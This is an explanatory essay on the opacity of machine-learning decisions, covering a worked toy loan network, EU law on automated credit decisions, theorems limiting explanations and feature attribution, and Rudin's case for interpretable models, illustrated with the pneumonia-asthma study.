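# Why the decisions of learned AI systems are hard to explain, and what documentation can add

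## How a learned system decides, and what it means to ask why

A learned model, often called a self-learning system, is a computer program that derives its decision rules from examples instead of having a person write them. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals use them to help read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones. Many are black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other, even with full access to its code and every number inside it. This difficulty has led to a research field, explainable AI, and to laws on what people may demand to know when an automated system makes a decision about them.

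### Written rules and learned weights

Suppose a bank asks a programmer to automate decisions on small loans. The programmer might write a line of code that rejects anyone whose debt exceeds 60% of income. When an applicant asks why the bank turned her down, the programmer can point to that line, and usually to someone in the credit department who wanted it and had a reason. The program may be long and badly organised, but a person wrote every rule in it.

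Training starts from examples. The bank gathers records of past borrowers and gives each a label, the answer the model should learn to reproduce, which here is whether the borrower repaid. The developer picks a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual training process. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and a training procedure, most often a form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Developers then try the model on a test set, made up of examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they usually put it to use; otherwise, they change the settings and train again.

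Developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data. But as Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), they do not typically decide the final values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the system solves the problem. Zednik also sees this as a strength, because training often finds subtle and unintuitive solutions that programmers would be unlikely to think of.

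Most systems called "self-learning" stop changing once training ends. The developers freeze the weights, so the system applies the same numbers to the first applicant and the ten-thousandth. A chatbot that seems to remember last week's conversation usually does so because its operator feeds the old text back in as input. Some systems do keep learning in use, and *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a doctoral thesis on AI in medicine, has a chapter on the drawbacks of continual learning. A bad decision is easier to investigate when the model is frozen, because the model that produced it still exists and the investigator can run it again. If the model updates itself, the investigator needs a copy from the day of the decision.

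### A loan network small enough to read

A neural network, the commonest kind of black box, is a chain of simple sums. Here is a very small one for loans. It has two inputs, income and debt (in tens of thousands of euros, say), and two intermediate quantities, which researchers call hidden units:

```
h1 = max(0, income - debt)
h2 = max(0, debt - 0.5 x income)
score = 2 x h1 - 3 x h2
```

The expression max(0, ...) turns any negative result into zero. The bank refuses applicants whose score is negative. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, the first hidden unit is 4 - 3 = 1 and the second is 3 - 2 = 1. The score is 2 - 3 = -1, so the bank refuses.

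Every step of that calculation is visible, but none of them contains a reason. The -3 is there because it lowered the loss. A person might read h1 as money left over and h2 as a penalty for heavy debt, but that is the person's interpretation of the arithmetic.

Some algebra shows that the network refuses a loan exactly when debt exceeds 70% of income. When debt is between half of income and all of it, both hidden units are above zero and the score is 3.5 x income - 5 x debt, which turns negative once debt passes 70% of income. Applicants with less debt than that range always get the loan, and applicants with more never do. The figure 0.7 isn't among the weights. It results from how they combine, so someone who read them one by one would miss it. Knowing the rule also doesn't explain why the threshold is 70% rather than 60%.

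One more round of training shows where such a figure comes from. The new record is a past borrower with the same income of 4 and debt of 3 who did repay, so the target score is +1. The network gave -1, so the error is 2 and the squared loss is 4. One step of gradient descent (with a step size of 0.1, and on the last two weights only, to keep the sums short) changes the 2 to 2.4 and the -3 to -2.6. The borrower's score rises from -1 to -0.2, and the cut-off for everybody rises from 70% of income to 74%. Training on a single record made the system more lenient without anyone at the bank deciding that it should be, and in real training thousands or millions of other records change the same weights before and after it.

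In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters, for anyone to download (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A person who read one weight a second would need about 31,700 years to read them all. Analyzing them would be harder still, because the algebra above took the cases one at a time, according to which hidden units were above zero. Two units allow at most four cases, while fifty allow more than a quadrillion in principle, even if many of them can never occur. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a 2026 paper on the same problem in science, cites an argument by Beisbart and Räz that people cannot follow these computations in reasonable time, whether in training or in getting from one input to its output.

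Zednik notes that many deep networks learn patterns that stand for abstract properties of their data, and that these patterns do not map neatly onto individual weights. Even someone with enough time to inspect every weight would therefore be looking for an explanation at the wrong level.

### Four questions inside one "why"

The refused applicant who asks why may want to know any of four things, and they call for different kinds of answer.

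She may be asking which inputs mattered. Her score rises at a rate of 3.5 per unit of income and falls at a rate of 5 per unit of debt. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, both rates are 2. So even in this tiny network, the answer can differ from one applicant to the next. For larger models, researchers have built attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to one decision.

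Or she may want to know what computation ran inside. For the loan network, the three lines above are a complete answer. The complete answer for a large model is billions of multiplications, which is useless to nearly everyone. People want a shorter account in terms of meaningful parts, and someone has to discover it.

Third, she could be asking which records, labels and settings in training produced the rule. Stein and Raidl call not knowing this "learning opacity", and they distinguish it from not knowing what patterns the finished model encodes. They argue by analogy with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each update feeds into the next, and the course of training depends on the particular data. Removing these features would change how such systems learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. This argument is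 conceptual and leaves open how much an investigator can find out about any one decision. It does fit with their report that designers who can watch the whole training process still struggle to explain what happens in it.

Biologists have long kept these last two questions apart. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, set out four separate questions about it, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies an adapted version of them to machines. One is what internal mechanism causes a behaviour, and another is how the machine acquired that behaviour through its data and training methods.

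Finally, the applicant may be asking whether the decision was justified. That depends on lending law, on the bank's policy, on whether people with debts above 70% of their income in fact default, and on whether it is fair to treat them alike, so inspecting the network cannot answer it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, adopts a distinction from earlier work between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Brandes finds the same distinction in European Union law, where judges treat a missing or inadequate statement of reasons and an unlawful decision as separate defects. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) differs slightly in treating explanation as part of justification. On either view, the bank could explain the mechanism flawlessly and still have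 treated the applicant wrongly. It could also have refused her rightly without being able to say how the model reached its decision.

The common remark that even experts cannot explain these systems is true only for some questions. A computer scientist given the loan network can identify the inputs and trace the computation in a few minutes. She can also say what training contributed if somebody kept the data and the settings. She has no special authority on whether a decision is justified. With a trillion-weight model, she can still change an input, run the model again and see whether the output changes, which tells her something about what mattered. She can print out the computation but cannot explain it in words, and often she has never seen the training data.

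Whether an answer is useful also depends on who is asking. Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements relevant to understanding it. In a bank, a teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while an engineer who has to repair the model needs to know the internal quantities that turn inputs into outputs.

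### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

Most later writers on opacity start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out the three sources of opacity she identified. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is lack of technical skill, because most people cannot read code. The third is the learned models themselves, because they optimise over a huge number of dimensions at once and humans do not reason at that scale or in that style.

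Secrecy, people's lack of technical skill, and the opacity of the models themselves are worth separating because they need different remedies. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) reviews the options. Education can help people who lack the skill to understand a system, and so can independent experts who advise those affected. Secrecy is hard to get rid of because companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. The main approach the paper describes for opaque models is to replace them with models simple enough for people to read, though these may be less accurate.

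Only this last source of opacity defeats experts. If a court orders a company to give a skilled expert witness the source code, the weights and the training data, secrecy is no longer an obstacle, but she still has no procedure for turning a trillion numbers into a reason. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise observes that people who could in principle understand a machine cannot do so in practice, because it has too many connections to examine as a whole. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the expert may not know how a system found a pattern, "or even what the pattern is". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes the stronger claim that opacity is intrinsic to the mathematics of these systems and not merely a result of secrecy or poor documentation. If that is right, better documentation will not make the computation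 readable, though it might still help with the question about training.

### What European law accepts as an explanation

European judges have had to decide what a company must tell someone in the applicant's position. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. It claimed that the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

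CK then tried to have that ruling enforced, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the firm must hand over. The expert listed the data about CK that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data count as the same. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the firm's answers.

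The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, a court could find it enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

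In the loan example, the bank could not simply send the applicant the three lines of arithmetic, but it might satisfy the law by telling her that she would have had the loan with a debt of 2.8 instead of 3. That answer is about inputs, and the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise emphasizes which personal data the company used and how. The word "actually" also requires the explanation to be faithful, which means it must match what produced the decision and not merely sound right. On the Vienna court's account of the facts, there were clear signs that what CK first received was not faithful. The judges did not ask for a history of the training. They left the question of whether the decision was justified for the next stage, since the purpose of the explanation is to let the person contest the decision. The EU's later AI Act adds a right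 to explanation for certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

The judges ruled that a company invoking a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national law may not exclude access as a general rule. This addresses secrecy, and the requirement for plain language addresses lack of skill, but the judges did not address scale in the same way. The Vienna expert evidently thought that the firm had a formula to hand over and that a list of factor values would show how it worked. With a large neural network, the company itself may not know the principles its model applied. It can still vary the inputs and report what changes, which is probably why the judges' suggestion about different results is the easiest part of the ruling to apply to such a network.

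### The claim that records can find the fault

Other European guidance recommends keeping records. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), presented by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers, list transparency as one of seven requirements and treat traceability as part of it. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, reproduces the passage on traceability. Developers should document the datasets and processes behind a system's decisions "to the best possible standard", including data gathering, data labelling and the algorithms, as well as the decisions themselves. According to the guidelines, this "enables identification of the reasons why an AI-decision was erroneous", which could help to prevent future mistakes.

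The claim that training records can reveal the fault behind a single decision is a strong one. Suppose a clerk at one of the bank's branches had entered repaid loans as defaults. Nobody could see that from a weight of -3. A record of who labelled the data, and how, might lead an investigator straight to the branch, but it wouldn't prove that the clerk's errors caused this refusal, because the cut-off of 70% came from all the borrowers' records together. To prove that, she would have to correct the labels, train the network again and see whether an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 now gets the loan. That takes seconds for a network this small, but for a model with a trillion weights it would cost far more than any one complaint could justify.

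Which record helps also depends on what went wrong. If a teller mistyped the applicant's income, a log of the decision would show the mistake, but even careful documentation of the training data would not. Brandes observes that datasheets and model cards, the standard documents for describing datasets and models, do not record particular decisions. The expert group's sentence covers both kinds of record and both kinds of error. We can test it only on cases where a system decided wrongly and someone had the records, by checking whether the records helped them find the flaw.

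## Mathematical limits on explaining a model's behaviour

*Brokerage in the Black Box* holds that opacity is intrinsic to the mathematics of learned models. If so, it should be possible to prove it. Since 2020 several groups have proved limits on explanation, using different definitions of an explanation. These limits still allow the refused loan applicant more of an explanation than she might expect.

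### Complete explanations and their length

The broadest result is in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026), which proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short enough for a person to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. The paper's standard for faithfulness is strict: an explanation is completely faithful only if a computer, given the explanation and a fixed set of rules for reading it, can work out the probability the model gives to every possible output, to any desired precision.

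The proof relies on two measures. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The string 01 repeated a million times has two million characters, but one line of code prints it, so its complexity is tiny. The shortest program that prints the results of two million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the results themselves. Suzuki and Wang use a version in which the program receives the user's prompt as input, and the prompt doesn't count toward the program's length. They call an environment complex if the right outputs have high complexity even when the prompt is known.

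Perplexity is one divided by the probability a model gave the right output. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, 3, is the surprisal in bits.

Now suppose someone has a completely faithful explanation of how a chatbot responds to one prompt. She can list all possible replies in a fixed order and give each a slice of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability. Pointing to a slice of width 1/8 takes about 3 bits, and pointing to a slice of width q takes about log2(1/q) bits. Anyone with the explanation can work out the same slices, so the explanation and the pointer together are enough to recover the right reply. In effect they are a program that prints it, and no such program can be shorter than the reply's Kolmogorov complexity. Therefore:

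```
explanation length + log2(1/q) >= complexity of the right reply
```

Lengths are in bits, and q is the probability the model gave to the right reply. The exact theorem also has a small logarithmic term and a constant. The constant depends on the programming language and the rules for reading explanations, but is the same for every model. If the model performs well, the second term is small, so a complex right reply requires a long explanation.

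### How long is long?

Suppose the right reply has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model gave it a probability of 1 in 2^2000. That is a respectable probability, because there are an enormous number of possible replies of a few hundred words. The surprise is 2,000 bits, so the explanation needs roughly the remaining 8,000. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,140 characters, or some 200 words of English, which a person could read.

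For a single prompt, the bound can never be much higher than the length of the output, because a program can always store the full text and print it. A 500-word reply has about 2,800 characters, so the minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation cannot be much more than that. A loan decision is a single bit, which is negligible compared with the constant, so the theorem sets no meaningful limit on how briefly the bank could explain the model's response to one applicant.

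The bound can be much larger for a whole model because the same argument applies to a batch of prompts taken together. For example, a chatbot might always give the right phone number for each of a million people, where every number is seven random digits. The numbers have a complexity of about 23 million bits, and the chatbot gives each correct number a probability of 1, so a complete explanation has to contain the phone book in some form. Saying that the chatbot memorised the number for that name is still a good explanation of any one answer.

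Randomness alone does not make explanations long. If the right output is 10,000 fresh coin flips, its complexity is about 10,000 bits, but even the best model's predictions leave 10,000 bits of surprise, and the two cancel out. Suzuki and Wang note that the inequality implies nothing about explanation length if one replaces complexity with entropy, the average surprise that even a perfect model cannot avoid. To show that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, they use an environment in which the right output is always the same long, patternless string. So the explanation must be long when the model has stored a lot of fixed detail, as in the phone book.

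A model with 7 billion weights, at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. That size is a good reason not to count the weights as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shorter one. The rule "refuse if debt exceeds 70% of income" is completely faithful to the loan network's decisions and much shorter than the network.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, had already proved a simpler limit. An explanation shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the model must differ from the model on some inputs, because otherwise it would itself be a shorter program that reproduces the model. Those inputs may not matter to anyone. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region. For applicants whose debts are below half their income, the loan network's score is just 2 x (income - debt), and the second hidden unit does not affect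 it.

Suzuki and Wang's claim that chatbots and image generators work in very complex environments is a hypothesis, because nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment. They support it by pointing out that no program wrote text well before large language models did. The hypothesis is plausible for general-purpose systems but much less so for a bank's loan model. An explanation must also be short to be understood, but even a one-line formula can baffle its reader. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations are always incomplete. The advice to researchers seems sound, but "always" is too strong, because the theorem does not rule out full explanations of small models in simple environments.

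### Attribution scores and nearby inputs

Attribution methods score the inputs to one decision, but people often read the scores as advice on what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this reading can be badly wrong. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and a reference output, such as the average over other cases. It is linear if each input's score for the sum of two models equals the sum of its scores for the two models separately.

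For example, suppose two models score applicants by debt alone, and a bank refuses anyone with a negative score.

| Debt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 2 | 1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
| Model B's score | 2 | 1 | -2 | -1 | 0 |

An applicant with a debt of 3 scores -1 under both models and is refused. The average score over the five debts is 0 in both models, so any complete method that compares her with this average must give debt an attribution of -1 in both. If the method instead compares her with someone who has no debt, the attribution is -3 in both. Under model A she would get the loan by cutting her debt to 2, but under model B that would lower her score further, and she would get the loan by borrowing more. Any rule she uses to decide from the attribution whether to raise or lower her debt gives the same advice for both models, so it is wrong for one of them.

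Completeness causes the problem because it ties the attribution to the reference output, which depends on how the model behaves far from her case. The theorem applies to classes of models rich enough to allow such constructions, including neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for these classes, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in an input. The same holds for related tasks, such as telling people how to get a different decision.

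The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often training produces models like Model B, which is a strange way to lend money. The attribution of -1 correctly measures how the applicant's score compares with the average, but not what would happen if she paid off some debt. To find that out, the bank can run the model again with a debt of 2 and a debt of 4. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach of stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

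Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, as income and the ratio of debt to income are, no ranking of them by overall importance to a model can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, meaning that it never declares a tie. They had a computer check the core proof in the proof language Lean. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another run an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking without ties has to change between the two models, so it can't be stable.

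Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties. This may help a bank describe its lending in general, but it is less useful to the refused applicant, because her refusal came from one particular model. An accurate explanation of that model remains accurate even if another model would have relied on something else.

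### The search for a smallest reason

Another kind of explanation, a sufficient reason, is a set of facts about a case that settles the decision whatever the other facts are. It lists facts without scoring them. Suppose a bank gives 4 penalty points for a past default, 2 for having no savings, 2 for a new job and 1 for a new account, and refuses anyone with 5 or more. An applicant with all four has 9 points. "You have a past default and no savings" is a sufficient reason for refusing her, because those two facts alone make 6 points. It is also a smallest sufficient reason, because no single fact reaches 5.

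*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is for a computer to find such reasons in different kinds of model. The points system is a linear model, in which each fact adds a fixed amount, so the search is easy. The computer takes the facts with the most points first and stops when the total reaches the threshold. This method fails for a neural network because the effect of one input can depend on the others. The computer has to find a set of inputs and also check that no values of the remaining inputs would change the decision.

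Trying every possibility becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 142,506 possible sets of five. Holding one set fixed leaves 25 inputs free, with 33.5 million combinations of values, so checking every set takes nearly 5 trillion runs of the model. With 100 inputs, the same check takes about 3 x 10^36 runs.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems of this kind. The class NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. The class coNP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these. The class Σ2p is one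 level above NP, and a typical problem in it is to decide whether some choice works against every possible response. The results below, from Barceló and colleagues, apply to models with yes-or-no inputs. The decision diagrams they studied are a family of flowcharts that includes decision trees.

| Task | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
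| Check whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

These labels mean "hard" only if P and NP differ, which no one has proved. If they do, no algorithm can solve the NP-complete tasks in polynomial time in every case. If P equals NP, every task in the table has a polynomial-time algorithm, even for neural networks. Concluding that smallest reasons are harder to find in networks than in decision diagrams requires the stronger assumption that Σ2p is larger than NP. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions.

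The middle column shows why these results should not be equated with readability. People can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom, yet finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for trees. Barceló and colleagues say that their notion of interpretability is not definitive. The ranking also depends on the question. When some inputs are fixed, counting how many combinations of the rest lead to acceptance is easy for decision diagrams, but for linear models it is in the same hard class as for networks.

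Much of the difficulty comes from insisting on the smallest reason. In the points example, "no savings, a new job and a new account" also makes exactly 5 points. It is one fact longer than the smallest reason, which an applicant would probably not mind, but none of the three facts can be dropped. A computer can find a reason like this by starting with all the facts and going through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still settle the decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that this takes only polynomial time for decision trees. With a neural network, each check is hard in the worst case, but there are no more checks than inputs.

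Developers can also build networks that are easier to explain. In a neural additive model, a separate small network handles each input and the model adds up the results, so the inputs cannot interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that finding a smallest reason is much easier for these models. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, although each check can still be hard. However, such a model cannot learn, for example, that a large debt matters less when income is high.

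In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) reintroduced some feature interactions. They proved that the search becomes Σ2p-hard again even if each part of the network sees only a small, fixed number of inputs. They describe the computation required as exponential, but this result shows only that, under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of checks is not enough. Many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

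The same researchers found two ways around the obstacle. One is to keep the interactions sparse, so that the parts of the network overlap little. The other is to require a stricter kind of reason that holds even if each part of the network receives a different value for the same free input. Such a reason is always valid but may include more facts than necessary. On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues got much smaller reasons than standard algorithms give, often in less time. The models they explained were also much more accurate than ordinary additive ones.

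### Worst cases and actual models

The table's row on smallest changes applies to the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which tells a customer how different data would have changed the result. Checking that a given change would alter the result takes one run of the model, but proving that it is the smallest such change may be infeasible for a large network. The bank can therefore truthfully tell the applicant "with a debt of 2.8 you would have had the loan" without knowing whether a smaller change to another input would also have worked.

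The proofs are valuable because they rule out whole families of methods at once. No future refinement of SHAP that stays complete and linear will reliably show applicants which way to change their inputs, and a vendor who promises a short and completely faithful account of everything a general-purpose chatbot does is almost certainly promising too much. But even when no method of a given kind always works, one may still work on the model an investigator is examining, or she may find a partial explanation that is good enough for her purpose. The loan network uses the same max(0, ...) units as the networks in Barceló and colleagues' hardness proofs, yet a page of algebra was enough to find the rule behind every refusal it makes.

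## Comparisons of black-box models with models people can read

If a bank learns that its network refuses exactly those loan applicants whose debt exceeds 70% of income, it can replace the network with that rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes a similar argument against using black boxes in courts, hospitals and banks. An explanation that completely matched a black box could replace it, so if people still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin concludes that developers should build readable models from the start, and that they would often lose little accuracy by doing so.

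### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

An explanation that correctly predicts the black box's decision for 90% of a bank's applicants is false for the other 10%. The bank can catch those cases by comparing the two outputs, but a match doesn't show that the explanation is right, because it can reach the same answer using different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a tool that used only those two factors could produce the same pattern.

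This argument works best against simplified models of the whole black box. It doesn't refute a statement such as "with a debt of 2.8 you would have had the loan", which the bank can check on the network itself. Rudin separately objects that such statements don't help a judge or loan officer who has to weigh the model's output against facts missing from the database.

For the claim about accuracy, Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with this complete model for predicting arrest within two years:

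```
if age 18-20 and male:                     arrest
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:  arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:        arrest
else:                                      no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It looks for the list with the lowest sum of the share of past cases it gets wrong and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the short list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. The list is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

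The comparison with COMPAS is good evidence against secrecy and long questionnaires but weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that people could read it if its owner published it. A fairer test is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted a readable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

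### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of black box, including neural networks, on 13 public tables of data. On the eight tables with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an email is spam, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive model, which has one curve for each input and adds up their values, had an average of 0.900, and a plain linear model 0.883. This means that out of 1,000 pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case, the black boxes ranked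 about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model about 100.

Whether that difference matters depends on the decision. It may be larger in practice, because 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box and a developer would pick the best one for each table. The spam table also requires a model with 57 curves, which is hard to call readable.

Selbæk and Hammer also asked what people lose when a developer keeps the black box and explains it afterwards. They turned each explanation into a model by reading off the effect of every input and adding up the effects. The model they rebuilt from SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, had an AUC of 0.895, nearly level with the additive model trained directly on the data. Both fall short of the black boxes, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute that gap to the effects of combinations of inputs, which no additive explanation can convey. Suppose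 a black box assigns these risks of default to four equally large groups of applicants:

| | Old job, small debt | New job, small debt | Old job, large debt | New job, large debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Best additive summary | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

According to the summary, a new job adds 20 points to every applicant's risk, but in the black-box model it adds nothing for an applicant with a small debt.

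Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, an additive explanation of a black box loses the same information as fitting an additive model from the start. The black box can still use combinations of inputs to predict, so the bank keeps the extra accuracy while the applicant gets an explanation that omits its source. The exact result doesn't hold when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data, but the loss remains considerable. Across all 13 data tables, the models rebuilt from SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs.

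### The Rashomon effect

Rudin also suggests why simple models often predict about as well as black boxes. When data are limited, many models that work quite differently usually predict almost equally well. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the group of near-best models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this as a theory about typical datasets, so a particular dataset may have no simple model that predicts as well. The theory is still a good reason to look for a readable model before using a black box.

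The same effect makes it harder to explain to an applicant why she was refused a loan. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers and finds two rules that each classify 900 of them correctly. One refuses people whose debt exceeds 70% of their income, and the other refuses people with less than two months' pay in savings. An applicant with too much debt but enough savings gets the loan only under the savings rule. An applicant with too much debt and no savings is refused under either rule, but the reason the bank gives her depends on which one it happened to adopt.

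Both rules are readable, so readability does not solve this problem. With learned models, the choice can depend on accidents of training. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) notes that learning algorithms are highly sensitive to tiny changes in the data, even to the order of the examples. Even a faithful explanation doesn't show why the bank used this model rather than an equally good one that would have accepted the applicant. If the bank kept the alternatives, it could at least check whether they would have refused her too.

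### The asthma patients

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method.

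A separate system that learned readable rules from the data produced a strange rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that acted on the prediction and sent these patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

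The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma entry, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead, in which a researcher could correct the asthma error by changing one weight.

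Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model that also had terms for ten pairs of inputs on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. A doctor can view each of the additive model's 56 terms as a graph and delete or redraw any that seem dangerous. The asthma graph showed the old error. Others showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph showed that the records had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

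The original researchers had missed some of these patterns. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, the 1990s network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody suspected this, because the rule-learning system had produced no rules about either one. If the researchers had used only a neural network, they might not have noticed the asthma problem either.

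Even a readable model doesn't explain everything. Intensive care was not among the 46 inputs, so no graph could show why asthma seemed to protect people. Finding the reason required knowing how hospitals had treated the patients in the training data.

### The case for relying on tested black boxes

The main argument for using black-box models also comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should choose whichever system does best in careful trials, even if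 doctors cannot read it, because a less accurate model would miss more diagnoses. The hospital should then restrict the system to the task on which it was tested and keep checking the results.

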